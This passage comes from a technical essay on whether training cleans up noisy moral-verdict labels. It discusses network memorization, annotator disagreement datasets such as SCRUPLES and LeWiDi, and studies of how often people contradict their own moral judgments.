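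In a second experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal mislabelled one CIFAR-10 class as another at rates from 0 to 100 per cent. The network's rate of giving the wrong label to new images of that class rose roughly in step with the noise rate, whereas the best possible classifier would ignore the wrong label until it became the majority and then switch completely. They call this distributional generalization, because the network's outputs on new cases have nearly the same distribution as the training labels. They conjecture that the match holds within any group of cases that the network could learn to recognise. They prove this for a method that copies the label of the nearest training example, but the support for neural networks is experimental.

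If a fully fitted network treated promise stories this way, it would call about 10.6 per cent of new, ordinary broken promises acceptable, because 10,000 of the 94,000 such stories in the training data have that verdict. Two networks trained on separate samples would disagree on

$$2 \times 0.106 \times 0.894 \approx 19\%$$

of those new stories, if their errors were independent. Nakkiran and Bansal did find, in other classification tasks, that two networks trained on separate data agree with each other only about as often as each agrees with the test labels. People who had hoped that training would make verdicts more consistent would then get a different answer on almost one story in five by switching to the other network.

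The same experiments suggest a remedy, which is to have several networks vote. Different networks make many of their errors on different cases, so the vote comes much closer to the best classifier than a single network does. Nakkiran and Bansal list both such ensembles and early-stopped networks as exceptions to their conjecture. A group of networks can therefore clean up errors even if each network has stored its own.

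### Why accuracy can require memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for some data, a learner must memorize labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. He treats the data as a mixture of many kinds of case, a few of them common and the rest rare, though the rare kinds together make up a substantial share. He assumes that a learner often can't predict the label for a rare kind from what it has learned about the others.

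When the training data contain only one example of some kind, storing its label helps if more cases of that kind appear later and is useless if none do. One example isn't enough to tell which will happen, so a learner that stores the useful labels has to store useless ones as well.

Feldman proves that, with correct labels,

$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of single examples not fitted}).$$

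Here $\tau_1$ is the share of future cases that one should expect to belong to a kind, given that the kind appeared exactly once in the training data. If $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind and $n$ the number of training examples, then

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}.$$

The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance that a kind with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once, so $\tau_1$ is an average of $\alpha$ weighted by that chance.

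Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples, and the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten possible labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15 per cent, and a learner that fits these single examples no better than by guessing has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

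The argument also covers noisy labels, but only if the recorded label of a single example is more likely to be correct than any alternative. Not fitting the example does less harm as that margin shrinks. Feldman says that memorizing mislabelled examples of a common kind is unnecessary and can be harmful, because the learner can infer the correct label from the other examples. His argument therefore gives no reason to store the 10,000 slips about ordinary promises.

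### A test on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the training images. For every training image, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. From this they calculated the image's memorization score and how much the image raised accuracy on each test image.

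On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these depended that strongly on only one training image. When they retrained without the helpful training images, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Almost all of this loss came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent.

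This is strong evidence that memorizing some labels is useful, though part of the effect comes from flaws in the data. The pairs with the largest effects were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which are common in CIFAR-100. More than 80 per cent of the pairs had smaller effects, and most of these showed similar objects photographed in different sessions.

The networks memorized 18,099 training images by Feldman and Zhang's threshold, but at most 1,015 of these clearly helped on a test image. Some of the rest might help on images outside the test set, though others are mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang attribute the tendency to memorize to tuning for long-tailed data with little noise. Moral verdicts may have a long tail and a lot of noise, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorizing errors may reduce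 accuracy when the noise rate is high.

### Promises made under threat

The invented data set also contains 1,000 stories of promises extracted by threat, for which "acceptable" is the correct verdict. A network that has learned only the common rule gives each of these stories a high probability of "wrong", so its loss on the recorded verdict is about 2.2. The loss is the same for a slip, so the loss on a single story doesn't distinguish an exception from a slip. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) likewise describes image networks as memorizing mislabelled and atypical examples in the same phase of training.

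Whether a learner should store one of these verdicts depends on how it classifies the story. Suppose it has seen only one story about a promise made under threat. If it treats the story as an ordinary broken promise with an unusual detail, it should ignore the verdict. Leaving aside the 5,000 lenient verdicts, the data contain 10,000 slips and 1,000 justified exceptions, so a recorded "acceptable" is correct only one time in eleven. If the learner instead treats the story as a new kind of case, to which the common rule may not apply, the recorded verdict is probably correct, because annotators slip about one time in ten. By Feldman's argument, the learner should then store it.

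If all 1,000 stories involve similar threats, the network doesn't need to memorize any of them, because the other 999 are enough to predict each verdict. It can learn one more rule instead of storing a list of exceptions that would take about 8,000 bits. Memorization becomes necessary when the exceptions have little in common. One person might break a promise made at gunpoint, and another might break a promise of secrecy to protect a child. If each of the thousand exceptions were the only one of its kind, the network would have to store all thousand verdicts to get similar cases right later. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features.

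Any method that prevents memorization, including stopping training early, may also keep the network from learning these isolated exceptions. Feldman and Zhang expect such methods to reduce accuracy most on groups with few examples. A developer who suppresses memorization to remove slips could produce a model that applies the common rule to people whose circumstances justify an exception.

### Storing errors while still applying the rule

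Someone who expects simplicity bias to clean up wrong labels can accept that networks memorize them and still deny that this makes their predictions on new cases worse. Du and colleagues' transformer did almost perfectly on new sums after memorizing its wrong training answers. A network that reproduced the noise rate would have got about 5 per cent of the new sums wrong. Liu and Lu also recovered a nearly perfect rule from networks that had memorized mostly wrong answers.

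Some results on images suggest the same. Wei and colleagues describe "benign memorization", in which a network fits random labels and still learns useful features, provided that it also trains on altered copies of each image. Researchers test for this by checking whether images with similar representations share a true class more often after training than before. Sharon and Dar recount a finding by Maini and colleagues that a few neurons scattered across the layers can be responsible for memorizing mislabelled or atypical examples. If those neurons do little else, the network could store errors without much damage to the rule.

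But another of Feldman and Zhang's experiments suggests that stored labels can affect much of the network. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets of the images. Only 38 images then counted as memorized, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already placed the odd images close to others with the same recorded label, so the last layer had almost nothing left to memorize. If a network did the same with a promise story wrongly labelled acceptable, it would represent that story much like acceptable ones, and it might give the same wrong label to new stories that resemble it.

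Networks can therefore store errors with or without spreading them, and the task probably affects which happens. An arithmetic rule gives the exact answer to every new sum, whereas a network that classifies photographs has to rely more on resemblance to the images it was trained on. Stories about broken promises seem closer to photographs, because their details vary and no exact formula gives the verdict. But a language model already trained on a lot of text about promises may need to rely less on resemblance to the labelled stories. A developer could test whether the errors spread by rewording the mislabelled stories and checking whether the fitted model gets them wrong more often than stories unlike any of them.

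## The view that moral disagreement is information and not error

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that every case has one correct verdict, which a recorded label either matches or misses. The invented promise stories met this assumption by stipulation. Many researchers who study how people label data reject it for questions of taste, interpretation and morals. They argue that if seven people in ten call an act wrong and three call it acceptable, the split is worth learning, and a model trained to answer "wrong" every time loses that information.

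### How people can disagree without error

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible. Plank reserves "error" for differences caused by, for example, a lapse of attention, and she avoids "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold. Developers usually remove variation by taking a majority vote or dropping the cases on which people differ. Plank wants them to keep and publish every person's label. Dropping cases wastes data, and she cites evidence that training only on high-agreement cases can make a model worse.

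Some of the best evidence that splits in opinion are real comes from a task with no moral content. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. The ratings form one hump if everyone holds the same opinion and moves the slider a little carelessly, and two humps if there are two opinions. They fitted both shapes to some of the ratings for each pair and tested the fits on ten others. Most pairs had a single hump, but about 20 per cent had a substantial second one, and the extra humps generally helped to predict the held-out ratings. People split, for example, over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

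Missing context could explain these splits, because raters may fill the gaps differently. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran a follow-up in which raters saw single words, whole sentences or a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They admit that longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could make raters careless. But carelessness should widen one peak in the ratings rather than create a second, and their measure of extra peaks rose between words and sentences, then stayed level.

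Moral judgments can differ for similar reasons. In the case of the man who promised to help his sister move house and then stayed in bed, one judge may think promises to family bind more strictly than another does. Two judges with the same values may still disagree if one assumes the man was ill and the other assumes he was lazy. There may also be no single answer to how tired someone has to be before a broken promise is excusable.

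Values can differ between groups. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, cite a finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowd workers about hate speech. Activists are rare on crowd-work platforms, so a majority vote there would usually go against them. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how developers collect and combine labels, describes majority voting as a main way minority perspectives drop out of training data.

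Voting can even create contradictions that no judge holds. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues imagine two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different panels, only one of which finds it offensive. If 70 per cent of people would call the promise story wrong, and two random panels of three judge two trivially different versions, each panel has a 21.6 per cent chance of a majority for "acceptable". The versions then get opposite labels 34 per cent of the time, even if every judge would give both versions the same label.

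Low agreement is common in such tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.27 for a data set about emotions and 0.46 for one about hate speech, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But careless judges also agree poorly, so these figures alone do not show that the disagreement is informative.

### What a seven-to-three split costs

For ten verdicts that split seven to three, the lowest possible cross-entropy was 0.611 with natural logarithms. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts this to bits:

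$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88.$$

Even a perfect predictor, which gives each verdict its exact share as a probability, therefore has an average loss of 0.88 bits per verdict. That is only 0.12 bits less than the loss from predicting a fair coin toss, which is 1 bit.

The minimum loss is the same whether the split comes from slips or from differences of opinion. Ten people with identical values who each slip three times in ten would produce the same expected shares. Information about the judge can distinguish the two cases. Suppose half the population calls the act wrong 95 per cent of the time and the other half 45 per cent. The overall share is still 70 per cent, but a predictor that knows each judge's group can reach an average loss of only 0.64 bits. If everyone slipped at random and at the same rate, knowing the judge would not reduce the loss.

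### Scruples

The largest test of these ideas on moral verdicts is *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021). It contains 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 verdicts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Commenters blame the poster, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. Half of the anecdotes have at least eight verdicts. A companion set, Dilemmas, contains 10,000 pairs of short actions, such as putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs and asking a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library. Paid workers chose the less ethical action in each pair.

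Nobody can reliably guess how a particular stranger will vote on a divisive anecdote, so perfect accuracy is the wrong target. Lourie and colleagues instead estimate the score of an imaginary predictor that knows what share of people would give each verdict, but not how the actual commenters voted. The true shares are unknown, and eight votes give only a rough idea of them. The method therefore starts by estimating, from all the anecdotes together, how divided cases tend to be. It expresses this as a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to different possible sets of shares. Adding the votes on one anecdote narrows the distribution for that anecdote. If $Y_j$ of its $N$ votes are for verdict $j$, and $p_j$ is the unknown true share, the estimated cost is the average of

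$$-\sum_j \frac{Y_j}{N}\ln p_j$$

over the shares that remain plausible. For seven votes against three, starting from the assumption that every share is equally likely, this gives 0.655. That is more than 0.611 because the true share may not be exactly 70 per cent.

Lourie and colleagues tested their estimate in simulations where they knew the true shares. It was off by 0.1 per cent with vote counts like the forum's and by 1.1 per cent with three votes per case. On the real test data, the cross-entropies in natural-logarithm units were as follows.

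| | Anecdotes | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every verdict | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| Best model | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Estimated best achievable | 0.742 | 0.498 |

For the anecdotes, the best achievable score is equivalent to 1.07 bits per verdict, so even a predictor that had learned everything it could about the vote from the text would leave much of the variation unexplained.

The best model seems to have covered two thirds of the distance from equal probabilities to that limit. But equal probabilities are an easy baseline to beat, because commenters blame the other person in 54.4 per cent of verdicts and ask for more information in only 2.1 per cent. Predicting these overall frequencies for every anecdote would give a loss of roughly 1.13, and the model has covered only about a quarter of the distance from there to the limit. Lourie and colleagues suspect that long, complicated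 stories are the main difficulty, since models did better on the short dilemmas.

Careless votes and mistakes by the software that extracts verdicts from comments also raise the estimated limit, because it counts them as disagreement. The calculation treats votes as independent, although commenters can read earlier verdicts before they post. Scruples therefore shows how unpredictable the verdicts are from the text, but not how much of that unpredictability reflects different values.

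### Disagreement and the model's own uncertainty

When a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7, this can mean that seven people in ten would call the act wrong, or that there is a 70 per cent chance that everybody would. Ordinary networks output the same number in both cases, so Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer to output a positive number for each verdict. The ratio of these numbers gives the expected share of people choosing each verdict, and their total measures the model's confidence in those shares.

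For example, outputs of 70 and 30 mean that the share of judges who answer "wrong" is very probably close to 70 per cent. Outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same ratio but mean that most judges probably give the same answer, though it is uncertain which. The chance that ten judges all answer "wrong" is 3.4 per cent with the first pair of outputs and 38 per cent with the second.

The training loss scores all the votes on a case together, so the network can learn which kind of uncertainty applies if each case has several votes. With only one vote, the loss reduces to ordinary cross-entropy and the total has no effect, so a network could not learn the difference from the invented promise stories, which have one verdict each.

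A simpler way to train on disagreement is to use soft labels with ordinary cross-entropy, so that a seven-to-three split becomes a target of 0.7 and 0.3. With some noise-robust losses, the model would instead learn a confident verdict from the same split. Lourie and colleagues compared the options with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. On the anecdotes they used for development, majority labels gave a cross-entropy of 1.043, while soft labels and the new last layer each gave 1.027. Counting every vote as a separate example gave 1.045, perhaps because a few anecdotes with thousands of votes dominated training. Soft labels also predicted the most common verdict better than majority labels did. These gains are small, given that the best achievable score was 0.735, but soft labels take no extra effort once a developer has the individual votes.

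### One output for each judge

Soft labels record how many people held each view but not who they were. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept track of who held each view by giving a network a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share a language model trained on every label, but each has its own final layer trained only on that annotator's labels. An application that needs one answer can take a vote across the predicted labels.

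They tested this on flagging hate speech in 27,665 social-media posts, most of which had labels from about three of 18 annotators. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flagged. Training on majority labels gave an F1 of 57.32 for predicting the majority. Predicting each annotator's label and then voting raised it to 59.49, while training a separate model for each annotator lowered it to 53.54, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts. On six emotions, the new method did better on two with all 82 annotators, and on four when they kept only people with more than 1,000 labels. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

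This design needs many labels from each person. A more flexible approach adds a description of the judge to the input. "Anna on this story" and "Ben on this story" are then different inputs, so if Anna says "wrong" and Ben says "acceptable", their labels no longer contradict each other.

Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, tried this with about 13,000 commenters and 210,000 verdicts from the forum that Scruples uses. Their simplest version converted each commenter's other comments into numbers and used the average to represent that commenter. When the training data included other people's verdicts on the same situation, the network predicted 86 per cent of verdicts correctly, compared with 70 per cent for always choosing the most common verdict.

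Little of that gain came from knowing the judge. A version that received only an identification number for each commenter reached 85.1 per cent, and 84.3 per cent on commenters missing from the training data, whose numbers gave it no information. It must have relied mainly on how other people had judged the same situation. On new situations, every method was less accurate than always choosing the most common verdict, which was right 71 per cent of the time. Plepi et al. report higher F1 scores for conflicts within families than for those between strangers or colleagues, and conclude that knowing the judge helps more when the people in conflict are close. The scores may also be higher because family conflicts are easier to predict.

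Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, had more success with new situations from the same forum. Without any information about the commenter, their model reached 67.0 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 56.0, averaged over the two verdicts. Adding the commenter's five earlier comments most similar to the new situation raised these to 71.4 and 62.6. Five random comments barely changed the accuracy, and using all the comments lowered it slightly. Comments mentioning the person's age, gender or other facts about their identity gave 67.4 and 58.6, so group membership seems to explain less than a person's earlier comments on similar matters.

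This is the best evidence here that some moral disagreement depends on who is judging rather than being random. The accuracy is still about the same as always choosing the more common verdict, although the higher F1 shows that the model is better at recognizing the rarer one. Comments about similar situations also carry information about how people in general judge them. Replacing a commenter's own comments with someone else's on similar situations would show how much of the gain is specific to that commenter.

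### The 2025 shared task

Learning With Disagreements is a series of competitions in which teams train models on data sets that keep every annotator's label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third edition, which had two tasks, predicting the share of annotators who gave each label and predicting each annotator's own label. The baseline always predicted the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower scores in the table are better, and the distances in different rows use different scales.

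| Data set | Annotators | Distance from the true shares, baseline and best | Error on individual labels, baseline and best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 1.170, 0.746 | 0.239, 0.156 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.518, 0.422 | 0.316, 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 3.231, 0.983 | 0.362, 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.595, 0.233 | 0.345, 0.124 |

The large improvements in the last two rows came from unusually rich data. The same four people labelled every item and explained their labels in writing, and the best systems used those explanations. The irony dataset, with hundreds of annotators and about five labels per item, is closer to what a developer would have for moral verdicts. On that dataset, only the winning team clearly beat the baseline at predicting individual annotators' labels.

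The three highest-ranked teams predicted each person's label first and then combined the predictions into shares. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed team's method, which put examples of a person's earlier labels into a language model's prompt. The winners used a similar method and found that the earlier labels helped a lot, while demographic details made almost no difference. Both findings fit Henderson and colleagues' results. However, the competition had no moral data set, and every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so it did not test how well these methods handle new annotators.

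### When one person gives both verdicts

Adding the judge to the input does not help if Anna calls a story wrong on Monday and acceptable on Friday. The story and the judge are the same both times, so the labels still contradict each other, and the network can at best learn how often Anna gives each verdict. Adding the judge can also make slips easier to memorize, because once every combination of story and judge is a separate input with one label, a large enough network can fit Anna's slips as well as her convictions.

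People who hold this view can accept that some labels are insincere or careless. Plank counts an annotator's uncertainty as a legitimate source of variation and lapses of attention as error, and says that separating errors from real variation remains an important challenge. One data set in the 2025 competition came from an attempt to separate them. Leonardelli and colleagues report that four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices, then judged whether each of the 1,933 label-explanation pairs was valid. If annotators reject their own label on a second look, it was probably a mistake. The same procedure could work for moral verdicts, although some people would reject their first verdict because they had changed their minds.

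A consistent difference between annotators can also be a consistent mistake. Ren (2025), in *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, proposes a network with extra layers for each annotator, much as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues do, but uses one version of those layers to estimate how often each annotator departs from a hidden correct label. Ren would treat as bias the differences that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues would keep as perspectives, and the labels alone are not enough to determine which is right.

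### Which verdict to act on

A model may correctly predict that 70 per cent of people would blame the man who stayed in bed, but this does not establish whether he was wrong. Lourie and colleagues say they are doing descriptive ethics, which studies what people judge to be right, and they warn that one community's norms may not suit another.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest passing the uncertainty on to the application that uses the model and handling it there. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest combining the predicted verdicts only at the last step, or withholding an answer and sending the case to a human when the predictions are too divided. In their hate-speech model, the variance among the predicted labels averaged 0.170 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.049 when it got it right, out of a possible 0.25. A threshold on this variance could therefore catch many wrong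 predictions of the majority label, but it would not catch cases where the majority is mistaken.

They also suggest adjusting one model to different value systems. This works when each person can have their own answer, as with a filter that hides posts a particular reader would find offensive. It doesn't help when a single decision, such as whether to remove a post for everyone, applies to people who disagree. Someone then has to choose whose verdict counts, however accurately the model predicts each one.

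A developer with a model of the full distribution of answers can still apply a majority vote, or require a larger majority when a mistake would be serious. A model trained on single labels may not allow that choice. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trained such a model and examined only the sentence pairs where its top answer matched the human majority. Its probabilities were still far from the proportions of human answers. The divergence was 0.37, while chance variation would have produced about 0.03.

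## How often people contradict their own moral verdicts, and whether at random

The expectation that training will remove errors from moral verdicts assumes that human errors are mostly unpredictable, so that they cancel. Disagreement between people is poor evidence for testing this assumption, since two people may hold different values. Response instability, where one person gives opposite verdicts on the same case on different days, is better evidence.

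### Repeating the same question

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports studies in which participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but the results come from the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers.

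For each person and repeated case,

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the person saw the case}}.$$

Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has an instability of 20 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues report overall instability of 10 to 18 per cent on controversial cases, although the averages for individual cases are somewhat lower. In the larger study, the averages were 12 to 14 per cent for the three cases designed to divide people and 1 per cent or less for the three designed to be clear. In the smaller study, the averages for the divisive cases ranged from 5 to 10 per cent.

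*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the case. It was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher when the features were evenly split.

These percentages understate how inconsistent the answers were, because stability cannot fall below 50 per cent and random answers average well above that when there are few repetitions. The participants with three sessions saw each repeated case six times, and someone who tossed a coin every time would average 66 per cent stability. An instability of 20 per cent is therefore more than half the 34 per cent expected from coin-tossing.

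In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated each killing on a seven-point scale, then rated it again 6 to 8 days later. Depending on the dilemma, between 8 and 20 per cent of them moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, with an average of 14 per cent. The reversals were spread across many participants. While 46 per cent reversed none of their six verdicts, 33 per cent reversed one, and most of the rest reversed two. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as unstable, so this instability may not be limited to dilemmas.

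The 14 per cent is the share of answer pairs that conflict, but a data set with one verdict per case contains only one answer from each pair. The more relevant figure for label noise is therefore the probability $m$ that a single answer departs from the person's usual verdict. Two independent answers conflict with probability $2m(1-m)$, so a conflict rate of 14 per cent corresponds to an $m$ of about 7.6 per cent, or somewhat more if some people waver more than others.

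### Slips and close calls

The kidney results rule out slips as the explanation for these departures, because slips should be roughly as common on clear cases as on hard ones, and people almost never contradicted themselves on the clear cases. Boerstler and colleagues also asked participants in the larger study to confirm each choice, and participants changed their answer in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. The participants weren't rushing either. On all three divisive cases in that study, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, averaging, in one case, 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1.

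A better explanation is that people waver when the two options seem nearly equal to them. Both kidney papers describe this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person gives each feature a weight and the weighted features add up to a priority score for each patient. If $d$ is the difference between the scores, then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = d.$$

With $d = 4$, the person departs from their usual choice only 2 per cent of the time. With $d = 2$ it is 12 per cent, and with $d = 0$ they are equally likely to choose either option. Someone with fixed values can therefore contradict themselves often when a case is close by their own standards.

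Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights separately for each participant and scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size. On the divisive cases, stability rose with the difference in scores (correlation 0.43). Without the scaling, this correlation could have arisen because erratic people tend to get small estimated weights, which make every case look close.

Keswani and colleagues also found that people's answers were less stable on cases they found close, and that people who weighed more factors were less stable. They measured the spread of a person's weights by entropy, which is 0 if one feature decides everything and about 2.08 if all eight count equally. In their regression, stability drops by about 8 percentage points when the number of equally weighted features doubles. The direction of cause is uncertain, because fitting a model to erratic answers tends to give every feature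 a little weight, so anyone who answered carelessly would seem to weigh many factors.

They conclude that instability is not just "random noise", because it depends on how people deliberate. They are right about which cases people waver on, but it does not follow that anything predicts which answer a person will give to a close case on a particular day. For errors to cancel, that answer has to be unpredictable.

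### When the decision rule itself changes

People also change their minds. To look for this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers in each session, then had the models from two sessions predict choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the models' agreement after a correction for chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

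Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but gave each answer as often as it usually does. If two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.7.

Two models, each fitted to 60 of a person's answers, will differ somewhat even if the person never changes. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by generating artificial answers to the same cases from a fixed list of priorities, applied with perfect consistency. In the larger study, models fitted to different sessions of these answers agreed on 88.6 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with 79.6 per cent for real participants. So more than half of the apparent change came from fitting models to so few answers. The rest doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's values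 changed, because models fitted to a person with fixed values who wavers on close cases would also agree less often than models fitted to a perfectly consistent rule.

Change over time is more informative, because wavering and small samples should not matter more when sessions are further apart. Keswani and colleagues found that model stability declined as the time between sessions increased, but the correlation was only −0.12.

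They then divided participants at the median on response stability and model stability. The 147 people who were high on both relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. That might reflect fatigue, or people might have worked out what they cared about. The 153 people who were low on both appeared to change their weights substantially, with a correlation of 0.74 between session and accumulated change. But accumulated change is a sum of squared differences, so it cannot go down and would rise even for someone with fixed values whose estimated weights varied by chance.

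A change of mind for good reasons should last, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round. People who had changed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again, which suggests that they were wavering on a close case rather than reaching a new conclusion. Only 16 per cent reported changing their mind about any dilemma after thinking or talking about it, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Most contradictions on such dilemmas over a week or two therefore seem to be wavering, though changes of mind could matter far more over years.

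Instability also makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained each neural network on 80 per cent of one participant's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. The test answers were unstable too, so the higher error rates may not mean that the networks failed to learn unstable people's values. If someone departs from their usual verdict one time in five, a network that always predicts the usual verdict will have a 20 per cent error rate even though it is right about what the person generally thinks. To find out whether training had cleaned the answers, one would have to compare the predictions with each person's usual verdict on cases they had judged many times.

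### When the question decides the answer

Some contradictions have a predictable direction. A valence framing effect occurs when people judge the same outcome differently depending on whether it is described positively, such as in lives saved, or negatively, such as in deaths. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments on moral judgement with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each description to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of people approve under one description, an effect of 0.22 means about 59 per cent approve under the other.

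Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both versions. They object that all the earlier work compared different people, which does not show how many individuals would contradict themselves. They conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

How the question is asked can have a much larger effect than how the case is described. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. Some participants chose the more right act or rated both. Others did a matching task, filling in a missing number of lives so that the two acts would be equally right. Suppose someone answers that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to be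 as right as an indirect killing that saves 5. That answer implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is more right than the indirect one.

An earlier poster by Landy and colleagues, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), reported the size of the effect. In one study, 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart. Their answers favoured the direct killing that saved 100 in 86 per cent of pairs when they matched, but in only 53 per cent when they chose or rated. If the students had simply wavered over the two weeks, they would have reversed in both directions, and the reversals would largely have cancelled in the averages. A gap of 33 points in one direction means the task changed at least a third of the verdicts. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) found the same kind of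 reversal when people weighed a treatment's effectiveness against patients' quality of life.

People also judge cases differently when they see them side by side. In the poster's first study, participants who saw only one type of act rated the direct killing as worse, at 0.13 compared with 1.32 for the indirect one. Those who saw both rated the direct killing 0.59 and the indirect one 0.50, which reverses the order, although the two ratings are nearly equal. Barak Corren et al. (2016) studied two dilemmas that people usually judge differently, apparently because the harm is intended in one and a side effect in the other. When people considered the two together, they tended to favour acting in both or in neither, so each person became more consistent, but different people moved toward opposite principles.

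### What the different contradictions do to labels

Suppose Anna judges stories about broken promises for a training set and sometimes contradicts herself. Her contradictions could have any of four causes, which differ in how she would judge a story on seeing it again and in the patterns they produce in the labels.

| Cause | If Anna judges the same story again | Effect on labels collected once |
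|---|---|---|
| Slip | She almost always returns to her usual verdict | Isolated errors, on clear and hard stories alike |
| Close case | She keeps wavering | Many departures near her own boundary, few elsewhere |
| Change of mind | She switches and stays with the new verdict | Older labels follow a different rule |
| Effect of wording | She repeats her verdict until the wording changes | The same verdict wherever that wording appears |

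Slips fit the cleaning view best, but the kidney studies suggest that they are rare, at least among people who pass attention checks. Most of the measured instability is on close cases. This violates the assumption of uniform noise, under which the rule with the fewest true mistakes also fits the labels best. If the error rate $\eta(x)$ varies from case to case, a rule's expected disagreement with the recorded labels is

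$$\mathbb{E}[\eta(x)] + \mathbb{E}\big[(1-2\eta(x))\,w(x)\big],$$

where $w(x)$ is 1 if the rule is wrong on case $x$ and 0 otherwise. A mistake therefore costs the rule less where the labels are noisier.

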